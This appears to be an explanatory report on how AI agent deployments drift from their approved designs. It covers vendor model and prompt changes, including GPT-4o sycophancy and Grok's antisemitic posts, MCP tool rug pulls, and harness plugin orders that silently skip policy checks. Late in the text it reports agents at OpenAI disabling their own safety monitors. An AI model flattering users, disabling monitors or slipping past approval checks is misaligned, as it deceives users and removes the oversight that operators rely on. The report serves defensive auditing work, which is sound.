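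The July incident had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code upstream of the bot, and the update restored instructions the company had retired. These included not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", matching the tone of a post, and replying like a human. Grok went on to post antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. The xAI explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) doesn't mention any tests before the release. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and found the lines responsible by ablation, removing parts of the prompt to see what difference each made. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

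A deliberate edit may have contributed as well. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI blamed the code update, and outsiders can't reliably tell how much each change contributed.

The July incident would be harder to detect by comparing the prompt with its approved version than the May incident, in which the prompt itself had changed. The extra instructions in July came from other code, so the main prompt file could have matched the record while the model received something else. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes the instructions of coding agents as a layered stack that the agent assembles, and notes that earlier research treated prompts as separate texts written by users.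 To be sure of claim 5, the shop would have to record the complete text that reaches the model, including anything the harness adds.

### When the supplier replaces the model

An announced replacement is the easiest model change to manage, because the customer can usually test the new model before switching, but it tends to bring other changes with it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, explains that each model behaves slightly differently and that the company spends time before each release adjusting the harness and product of Claude Code, its coding agent, to the model. The shop's staff also wrote their prompt while watching how one model responded. If they approve a new model, they will probably want to edit the prompt, and those edits need approval too.

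A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it there in May 2024. The update it completed on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains the model by scoring its responses on several signals and adjusting it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

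OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests before deployment measured sycophancy. A few expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

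OpenAI identified the problem after two days of monitoring, which included feedback from users. On Sunday night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback ended roughly five days after the release began. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

The ChatGPT example doesn't show how a tool-using system, such as a refund agent, would have behaved with the same model. If the shop's supplier made a similar update, the model name in the shop's records would still be correct, but a more agreeable model might request refunds for customers who simply insist. The policy check and the human approver would still guard against this, except where the check relies on the model's judgement, such as whether a customer's story is plausible.

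### The same model on different servers

A supplier can alter an agent's behaviour without retraining or replacing the model. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the output of several Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem, and *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial restatement, gives more detail.

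The largest fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

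Faults in a small share of requests can affect a larger share of an agent's tasks, because an agent calls the model many times per task. If each request had an independent 0.8% risk of a fault, a task with 20 requests would have a 15% chance of including at least one. The actual risks weren't independent because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to keep going back to it. The faults were therefore concentrated in fewer tasks. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

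The damage also depended on where customers obtained the model. The proportion of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two companies with the same model in their approved designs could have received noticeably different service that week.

Another fault, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips, lasted from 25 August to 2 September. It occasionally caused the model to output very unlikely tokens (words or parts of words), so users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code.

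The remaining fault was in the step that picks each token. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it chooses among the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Under certain conditions, this method returned wrong results and could leave out the most likely token.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related symptom, which also hid the deeper bug. They removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. They had a better reason for their change than the people in Parnas's account of ignorant surgery, but the result was similar. The removal exposed the bug, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

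Anthropic was running benchmarks and safety evaluations throughout. The company says, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), that these did not capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. According to the dates in that log, the routing fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September.

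Anthropic's repair replaced the approximate method with an exact one, so customers did not get back exactly the service they had before. According to the restatement of its postmortem, the change might slightly alter which tokens fall inside a common cut-off setting, and users may want to tune that setting again. A customer who had tested an agent in July would have had some reason to repeat the tests in October, even though everything was working.

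### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that users experienced as a general decline. The changes affected a setting, the saved conversation and the system prompt, but the model stayed the same.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
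| Old reasoning deleted when a user returns after an hour's pause | 26 March to 10 April | Faster restarts | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | Worse code |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. The change was deliberate. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly weaker results with much less delay, and the company explained the change inside the product. But most users keep the default, so from 4 March a company that had reviewed Claude Code at high effort was running a different agent unless it had set the effort level itself. Anthropic reversed the decision after users said they preferred the better results.

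The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. From the first long pause onwards, the model lost its earlier reasoning, including its reasons for the edits it had already made. Users said the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not.

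Anthropic added the word limits to make Opus 4.7, which was wordier than earlier models, more concise. They capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, so Anthropic released the limits with the model. Engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations only when they investigated the complaints. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, whose users had also received the limits meant for 4.7. Anthropic now plans to restrict such instructions to the model they are written for.

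Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Many staff were also using different builds from the public one, according to InfoQ (2026). One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had moved from reading code before editing towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in her report, but the symptoms she described are consistent with it. She could do this analysis because Claude Code had kept detailed records, as the shop's agent does under claim 4.

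The three changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a package that other developers use to build agents, but not customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface. As with the upgrade to LangChain's harness, a developer using the SDK could have kept the same model and instructions and still ended up with a different agent. A record of the approved system therefore has to include the package version and the values of its default settings.

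### What a deployer can notice

These accounts exist because something went visibly wrong and a company chose to explain it. They can't show how often suppliers change a model or its settings, or how many such changes do no harm. The companies' own tests did detect some problems, but mostly after engineers had learned from complaints where to look.

The shop can compare its own text, settings and software packages with the baseline without waiting for complaints. To check a model on a supplier's servers, it would need to test the output statistically. The incidents also suggest that the shop should run its test cases through the live system, with real conversation histories and pauses between messages. Anthropic's deletion bug would not have appeared in a fresh conversation, which is how most people would run a test.

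## How do tools change underneath an agent?

Suppose the online shop gets its order lookup from the warehouse company's MCP server. The warehouse company can then change the tool's definition or the code behind it without changing anything the shop controls. Whether claim 1 of the approved design (exactly three tools) and claim 5 (the tool definitions on record) stay true therefore depends partly on the warehouse company.

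### From installation to a tool call

An engineer enters the server's web address in the harness's settings, and someone at the shop approves the connection. From then on, the exchange follows the protocol's current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), in which the harness is the "client":

1. The harness asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, sometimes with optional fields such as an output format.
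3. The harness passes the definitions to the model, which returns a request to call the order lookup with a particular order number.
4. The harness sends the tool's name and the order number to the server, which runs whatever code it currently has under that name and returns the result.

At installation, the shop approved an address and perhaps the list of tools the server returned that day. The harness requests the list again in later sessions, and nothing in the exchange links the new list to the old one. The specification allows the list to "change over time", but a tool definition has no version field. A call contains only a name and inputs, so the server can't tell which description the model was given.

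Under the specification, a server that supports change notices should send one when its tool list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed, and the notice gives no details. It goes to the harness, which can fetch the new list and continue without telling anyone. If the warehouse company rewrites the code behind a tool but leaves its definition unchanged, the list stays the same and the change triggers no notice.

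Asking a person to confirm each call doesn't help much in noticing that a tool has changed. The Model Context Protocol recommends that someone always be able to refuse a call, and that the client show the inputs first. For an order lookup, that person would see an order number, which looks the same whether or not the tool has changed.

Security researchers call a malicious change to an already approved tool a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, gives the invented example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number after its provider adds code to upload the user's financial files. It says that clients typically don't fetch and check a tool's full definition again after the user approves it, so they don't ask for new approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also states that current clients don't alert users when a definition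 changes. Both statements generalize about many products, and some clients may do better.

### What the registry records

Most of the evidence about how often servers change comes from the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry. The MCP project describes it as a central store of metadata about public servers, with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft. Each record gives the server's name, a short description, a version, and the packages to install or the addresses to contact. Under the registry's versioning rules, publishers can't edit a published version's record, so any change appears as a new version.

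The record has no field for tool definitions, so the warehouse company could replace every tool on its server, keep the same address and never update the registry.

### A census of version histories

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, used the registry's version histories to count the servers that had changed. In August 2026 the registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, a program compared the description, packages and remote addresses in each version with those in the next. At least one of these fields had changed in 51.1% of those 8,900 servers.

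The census found that 40.6% of the servers changed silently, in that every identifier stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Most of these changes were probably less sinister than the term suggests, because any edit to a description counts as silent, even a corrected spelling mistake. At least one description edit occurred on 36.4% of the servers.

A change of host is more serious. The census found 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host. A client that looks up the name again will send its requests, possibly with customers' data, to a machine that nobody at the shop has reviewed. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

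The census found little sign of attackers. A scan of the source code of 14,353 servers found no hidden instructions to the model in the tool descriptions, though it would miss disguised ones. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Kraishan suggests that the changes and the weaknesses may both come from immature development practices. Only 56% of the scanner's findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real.

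Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, presumably counted from first publication. Publishers often notice mistakes soon after they publish, and someone who installs a server a month later gets the corrected version. Kraishan takes the median to mean that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day, but if the count does start at publication, this applies only to people who install a server on the day it appears.

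### Eighty-nine days of snapshots

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry through 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026. A program computed a hash of each server's record, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text does. On average, 11.9% of the records present at the start of a 30-day period changed within it, and the figures for three non-overlapping periods were 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. Only 3.3% of descriptions, which the registry limits to 100 characters, changed in 30 days.

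The changes were unevenly distributed. Of the 18,748 servers that appeared in enough snapshots, 75.2% never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

This makes it easy to overestimate how fast an approval goes out of date. On a median day, 1.47% of records changed. If every server had that same chance of changing each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 35.8\%$$

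which is three times the measured 11.9%. (The formula uses the unrounded daily rate.) Over 89 days the same calculation gives 73.1%, while the measured share was 19.1%, although that figure rests on only a few overlapping periods early in the study.

The formula fails because the same servers change repeatedly. If the same 15 of 1,000 servers changed every day, the daily rate would be 1.5%, but after 30 days still only 1.5% of the servers would have changed. The real registry is less extreme. Its 15,805 changes came from 4,652 servers, an average of 3.4 each, and 350 servers changed ten times or more.

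The average is therefore a poor guide to any one supplier. New servers change more often. In one group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Past changes also predict later ones. Among servers that were in the registry from the start, 31.2% of those that changed in the first half of the study also changed in the second, compared with 4.4% of those that had not changed in the first half.

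The shop could miss many changes if it rechecked only its most changeable suppliers. In Bharti's test, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught 26% to 29% of the known servers that changed next. It would have missed all the new servers, which made up roughly half of those that changed. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry.

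A review can also be out of date from the start. Bharti runs a scanner that uses a language model to judge the descriptions of registry servers. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 (4.0%) referred to text that the registry no longer published. In 379 of these cases, the text was already out of date when the scanner judged it, because it had read an old copy.

### Why the two studies differ

The figures of 51.1% and 11.9% have different denominators and cover different periods.

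| Study | Servers counted | Period | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Kraishan, recalculated | All 21,643 | Up to 11 months | 21.0% |
| Bharti | All present at the start | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Bharti | 18,748 with enough snapshots | Up to 89 days | 24.8% |

The 51.1% excludes the 12,743 servers with only one version, whose records can't have changed. Including them lowers the share to 21.0%. The longer period also matters less than it seems. The registry had only 3,510 servers at the end of April 2026, so most of those in the August census had been there for less than four months.

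The 21.0% and 24.8% figures are close partly by coincidence. Bharti counted a change in any field, apparently including the version number, while Kraishan compared only three fields. But the census includes every published version, and Bharti's snapshots, taken at most six times a day, miss corrections that a publisher makes within an hour or two. About one record in eight changed within 30 days, which is probably the most relevant figure for a server that the shop already uses.

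### Changes to the tools themselves

Researchers have to look at the code to see changes in tool definitions. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers from a public package store. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and dropped another 22.1%. The most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. On hosted servers, changes to parameters (the inputs a tool accepts) were more common. These percentages can't be compared directly with the registry figures, because they don't refer to a fixed period and the sample includes only servers the researchers could still run.

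A new tool would make the shop's claim 1 false if the harness passes the whole list to the model. Liu and colleagues also tested how such changes affect agents' work. They wrote 201 tasks for 123 servers and had the model Claude Opus 4.5 edit the servers' code over five rounds. The edits used 11 kinds of change based on the real histories and were meant to keep old calls working. Another model then scored the agents' work from 1 to 10.

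GPT-5.4's average task-completion score fell from 7.23 with the original tools to 6.24 after five rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77. Some weaker models didn't decline at all, mostly because they had scored poorly from the start. Newer models may cope better than any of the 12 tested.

| Kind of change | Effect on score |
|---|---|
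| New tool | −0.96 |
| New tool, with related descriptions revised | −0.90 |
| Tool description rewritten | −0.81 |
| Tool removed, with its main function moved elsewhere | −0.13 |
| Unneeded parameters removed | +0.08 |
| Tool replaced by an updated version | +0.10 |

These effects, for the three strongest models, are approximate because Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally among changes when several affected the same server. Still, additions and new wording seem to have done more harm than removals.

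In one task, a user wanted a list of morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original ticket tool, the agent searched by city and found all the trains. The tool's description was then edited to mention that another tool provided station codes. Searching by city would still have worked, but the agent looked up the codes, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains.

The agents had no memory of the earlier tools, so old habits can't explain the lower scores. A more likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original versions and checked them by running agents on those versions. A smaller test with real servers fits this explanation, because the same three models scored 4% to 12% lower with older versions than with current ones. That test compared current versions with older ones, not newer ones, so it doesn't show that real updates make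 agents worse. Both results suggest that agents do best with the versions their testers used, which for the shop are the versions it tested before approval.

Tool descriptions can also be wrong from the start. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 73% had repeated tool names. In 3,449 servers, a description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter, and 3,093 didn't describe what a tool returns. The paper attributes these problems to developers writing the code first and the description last.

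The wording of a tool's description affects whether a model picks it. When several servers did the same job, the one whose description met the researchers' standard had a 72% chance of being picked, compared with a baseline of 20%. A supplier that improves its description may therefore attract calls that used to go to another tool. If the warehouse company added a well-described tool for resending parcels, the shop's agent might start offering replacements to customers who would once have received refunds.

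### A new version of the protocol

The rules for connecting to tools can change too. On 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a revision that removes the opening handshake, in which client and server exchanged their versions and capabilities. Each request now carries that information.

Some of the changes affect how an agent works. A server that has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a basket, can no longer rely on the protocol's session. Model Context Protocol recommends that the server return an identifier for the model to pass back with the next call, so the link between calls now depends on the model's output. The revision also replaces the method for getting the user's confirmation during a tool call. If a supplier had built a safeguard on the old method, both its server and the shop's harness would need new code.

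In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly servers adopted the new protocol. They drew a random sample of 1,000 remote endpoints (the web addresses at which servers receive requests) from the registry and sent each endpoint one request in the old style and one in the new, on 24 October and again on 24 November. Among the endpoints whose responses showed which protocol they supported, 79.7% accepted only the old protocol in October and 72.9% in November.

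The change was less widespread than it appears from these percentages. Of the 422 endpoints that accepted only the old protocol in October and could be classified again in November, 27 had added the new one. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single domain. Those 16 and one other had required a login for the new-style request in October, so they may already have supported the new protocol then.

A client that supports only the new protocol can't connect to a server that supports only the old one, so Wang and colleagues advise clients to keep the old handshake as a fallback. If an upgrade to the shop's harness removed that fallback, the order lookup might stop working, though staff would notice. The shares may not apply to the shop's suppliers, because the study could classify only endpoints that responded without a login, and a warehouse company would presumably require one.

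The number of unreachable endpoints also rose from 40 in October to 119 in November, and 47 of the 119 were at one host. The registry showed little of this. Of the 86 endpoints that had revealed their protocol in October but not in November, 78 were still listed at the same address.

### What a live tool now does

None of the registry data can show what a live tool currently does. Bharti warns against leaving the 75% of servers with unchanged records unchecked, because their tools may still have changed. Wang and colleagues sent requests to real endpoints but did not call any tools, and they note that an operator can change the software behind an unchanged address.

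The most direct evidence comes from a small test in *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which sent the same inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed each server's version. Three of the seven changed after the researchers reinstalled the same version. Fixing a server's version doesn't necessarily fix the other packages it uses or any online service it calls, which may explain some of these changes. Sixteen servers are too few to estimate how often tools change across the whole registry.

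Even this method can miss a change, because it compares only the tool's responses to the test inputs. A tool that returned the right answers while secretly copying the conversation elsewhere would pass.

An agent can also appear to work normally while a changed tool gives it wrong data. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, substituted tools corrupted 15 of an agent's 16 tasks, and the usual measure of task success did not show the harm. At the shop, the order lookup might start including delivery charges in the order total, with no change to the tool's definition. The agent would then request refunds of the higher amount, and the policy check would allow them if it relied on the same lookup. All five claims would still be true, but the shop would be refunding delivery charges when it had never agreed to.

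## Can an agent leave its design through routine operation, with no code changed?

In the cases so far, someone changed a text, a model, a tool or code. But an agent system can also stop matching its approved design after an administrator restarts a component or a staff member clicks "always allow" on a request. Both are normal features of harnesses, and neither changes any code.

### Five relationships in five harnesses

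Xia and colleagues tested whether such operations can break a design. They chose five released harnesses (DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Claude Code, Deep Agents and Pi) and read the source code of 14 plugins that outside developers had written, 11 for DeepSeek Harness and three for OpenCode. They also ran ten of the plugins.

They were less interested in whether each component worked than in five relationships between components:

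1. The policy check decides before any action it covers goes ahead.
2. The check has the information it needs, such as whether a text came from an untrusted source.
3. A person's answer takes effect before the action it concerns.
4. An agent that resumes after a pause doesn't repeat completed work.
5. In a group of agents that share information, a member that has shut down stops receiving it.

The first is close to claim 2 of the online shop's design, and the third is close to claim 3. The fourth would also matter to the shop, because an agent that repeated completed work might pay the same refund twice.

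The researchers call their assessment procedure PatternOps. They first recorded each requirement and whether it came from a published description of the design pattern, a component's documentation, or the needs of the particular deployment. They kept these sources separate because a component can work as documented and still not meet the deployment's needs. They then identified what the relationship depends on while the system runs, which they call its carrier. The carrier was either the order or position of components or some retained state.

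Finally, they matched the records of each action, including the model's request, the policy decision, the operator's answer and the change to the file. They judged a requirement violated only if the records covered the place where the decision should have appeared. If the records had a gap there, they marked the requirement "unsupported". When a forbidden edit didn't happen, they didn't assume the policy had blocked it, since the operator might have refused it.

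### The order in which components run

In the main case, two plugins in DeepSeek Harness check an agent's requests to use tools. One sends requests to a policy service, and the other asks a person for approval. The harness passes each request through the plugins in order and, by default, stops at the first one that answers. If the approval plugin comes first and the person says yes, the action goes ahead and the policy service never receives the request.

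No setting fixes the order of plugins in the chain. A plugin joins the chain when it finishes loading, and if an administrator changes its configuration, the harness discards the running copy and adds a new one at the end. The policy plugin has an observe mode, which the study used for calibration, and an enforce mode. Xia and colleagues put the policy plugin first in the chain, confirmed that a test edit reached it in observe mode, and then made the documented switch to enforce mode. The switch moved the policy plugin behind the approval plugin, where it evaluated none of the next five edits. The policy prohibits one of those edits, but a programmed operator approved it and the harness carried it out.

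When the researchers turned the approval plugin off and on again, it moved to the end of the chain and the policy evaluated all five edits. The next mode switch undid this. Two systems with the same plugins enabled and the same final settings could therefore differ completely in which edits the policy evaluated, depending on what an administrator had done earlier.

The harness didn't start with the plugins in the correct order, so the researchers had to arrange it themselves. In all 24 starts where they recorded the order, the approval plugin came first, even though the configuration file listed the policy plugin first. According to a note in the harness's base profile, row order doesn't affect loading, but someone who read the file as a description of the design could easily assume that it does.

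If the shop's harness worked this way, the riskiest refunds would miss the policy check. A refund of $200 or less needs no human approval, so it would continue to the policy check. A larger refund would stop at the approval step. Staff might approve $450 for a non-returnable item, assuming that the policy check had already run. Claim 3 would still be true, but claim 2 would be false.

### Saved approvals and lost labels

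A saved approval caused a similar loss in OpenCode, where one plugin applies the policy only to requests that still need a person's approval. In four runs, the operator answered "always" to one request, which saved a rule allowing edits to any file. The next edit violated the policy but took effect without being checked, because the saved rule already allowed it. In two comparison runs, the operator answered "once", and the plugin checked every later edit against the policy. Revoking the saved rule also restored the checks.

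The plugin worked as documented. The mistake was relying on it to check all edits against policy when its developer had promised only that it would review requests awaiting approval. At the shop, clicking "always" on a large refund would break claim 3 for the next large refund and, if the policy check worked like this plugin, claim 2 as well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that always-allow choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". The person who clicks sees one fewer question and probably doesn't think of the click as a change to the design.

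A system can also lose state that it needs. Another plugin labels texts by how much the agent should trust their source, and blocks certain actions while an untrusted text is in the conversation. It kept these labels in its own memory. When the researchers changed only the plugin's log location, the harness restarted the plugin, and the new copy had no labels. The plugin then allowed a command it had blocked before the restart, although the untrusted text was still in the model's input.

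The other relationships also failed in some arrangements. In one form of review in Deep Agents, a person reviews several tool calls together, the system records any refusal as a message, and a later step must hold back the refused call. Calls that another component sent directly to the tools skipped that step. This broke the requirement in four of six tests. Three calls ran before anyone had answered, and one ran after the person had refused it. Another form of review, which applies the answer at the point where each call runs, met the requirement in all nine of its tests.

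When the researchers grouped a finished edit with a pending one, which the harness's documentation warns against, the agent repeated the finished edit after it resumed. In a refund system with that structure, approving one customer's refund could trigger a second payment to another customer.

### Why the component checks passed

DeepSeek Harness gave no sign that the policy had stopped evaluating edits. Both plugins were active, and the plugin manager raised no warning. The policy plugin still blocked a forbidden file read, because the approval plugin covered only edits and so didn't end the chain for reads. An administrator who tested the policy with a forbidden read would have concluded that it was working. When five models used the system with the approval plugin in place, they made 28 reads and 28 edits, and the policy evaluated every read and no edits.

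The problem didn't show in the quality of the agent's work either. In one task, a model had to add a feature to a plugin, and the researchers accepted the result only if all 390 of the plugin's existing tests passed. The model's work passed under two arrangements of the harness. The policy had evaluated all 44 of the model's attempts to edit files or run commands after the switch under one arrangement, and none of 19 under the other. The tests examined the finished code, which doesn't show whether the policy evaluated those attempts. A shop that judges its agent by customer satisfaction or correct refund amounts would miss the same problem.

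The researchers found the loss only by looking for the policy decision behind each edit. The shop would test claim 2 in a similar way, by matching payments to decisions.

### Repairs that failed and arrangements that held

The original pair of plugins had two faults. The approval plugin tended to load first at startup, and the policy plugin moved to the back at the switch. Fixing one fault did not fix the other.

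| Arrangement | Edits evaluated after a fresh start | Edits evaluated after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Original plugins | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Policy plugin repackaged as a single module | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| Policy plugin takes new settings without a restart | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Policy plugin always joins at the front | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Different approval plugin, which passes approved requests on | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
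| Harness asks for approval after the chain ends | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 |

An engineer who tried either of the partial repairs and tested only the operation that had caused trouble would have declared the problem solved.

The trust labels had a similar problem. When a conversation gets long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. A newer release of the harness had renamed some fields in the compaction record. The labelling plugin still looked for the old names, so it lost track of an untrusted text that the harness had kept word for word. One repair updated the plugin to use the new names. It worked after compaction but failed at the next restart, because the plugin still kept the labels in its own memory. Another repair rebuilt the labels from the harness's conversation history before each decision, and it worked after both compaction and a restart.

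The arrangements that worked have drawbacks and conditions. The researchers tested approval after the chain in a mode where every file edit needs permission, so models had to request wider permission even for edits that the policy allows. This approach also works only if no plugin ahead of the policy ends the chain. For the saved-approval problem, a check placed just before each tool runs saw every edit, but it had no way to ask a person, so it refused every edit that the policy would have referred to a person. A labelling plugin that kept no state stopped all eight edits it should have stopped, but it also stopped all four harmless ones.

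The wording of the design determines how strict an arrangement has to be. One version placed the policy after the approval step. This version prevented all six prohibited edits, but the policy evaluated only four of them because the operator had already rejected the other two. That would satisfy the shop's claim 2, which concerns only refunds that go out. It would not be enough if the shop also used the policy check's records to count how often the agent requests improper refunds.

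Xia and colleagues turn these failures into questions an architect can ask about a safeguard. For the shop's policy check, the questions are roughly these. Does every refund reach the check before the money leaves? Does the check act on every refund, including those someone approved in advance? Does the information it uses last as long as it is needed? Do the components that write and read that information use the same format? Who or what can change any of this? In the main cases, the harness could, and its developers had written neither the policy plugin nor the approval plugin.

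The study shows that these losses can occur in released software, but not how common they are. The researchers picked cases that would expose different arrangements, and the DeepSeek Harness versions were previews for developers. Most of the evidence on component order comes from one pair of plugins. Of three substitute plugins used to test the explanation, two reproduced the loss and the third avoided it by passing approved requests on. The arrangements that held were shown to hold only for the paths and sequences of operations that the researchers tried. Nearly all the operations were performed between tool calls, so the results don't cover a switch made during an edit.

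Agents can also weaken safeguards themselves. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), two agents did so during internal coding jobs at OpenAI in October 2026. OpenAI had not determined whether they were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring.

Xia and colleagues programmed their operator to approve the prohibited edit whenever the harness prompted it. A real person might have refused. Once the policy check is gone, that person is the only safeguard, so it matters how carefully people review requests before approving them.

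### Practical drift and the normalisation of deviance

Practical drift is Scott Snook's term for the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Each unit had adapted the rules to its own work. For example, helicopter crews and fighter pilots used different radio frequencies inside the same zone. These habits caused no trouble for years, until one group's safety depended on the other following the rules as written.

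Diane Vaughan introduced the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke up in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the booster rockets' seals that the design did not allow for, and each safe return made it easier to accept the damage as a normal risk. Vaughan argued that the people involved were largely following their organisation's procedures for accepting risk. In her account, practice moves away from an unchanged written rule, as it does in practical drift, but the standard of what is acceptable moves too, so people stop seeing a deviation.

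The shop's staff are supposed to open the order before they approve a refund above $200. It would be practical drift if, during a busy week, they started to read only the amount and the customer's name, and nothing went wrong because most refunds are legitimate. It would be normalisation of deviance if a monthly audit then found several refunds with no policy decision, and the team recorded "a few missing entries" as usual because no money had been lost.

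Snook and Vaughan reconstructed the histories of whole organisations. The available data on agents covers individual users, nearly all of them programmers, so it can show people becoming less careful but not how an organisation comes to accept that change.

### How approval changes with experience

Claude Code has traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file, though users could also turn on automatic approval for a whole session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

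Part of the increase may have little to do with how careful users were. Manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they preferred. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of these users may have wanted more automation from the start.

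Later figures from Anthropic suggest that many users who still get permission requests don't think about them much. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also using the results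 to support a product change. Still, the artificial setting was the same for everyone, so it is hard to explain the drop within a session by the setting alone.

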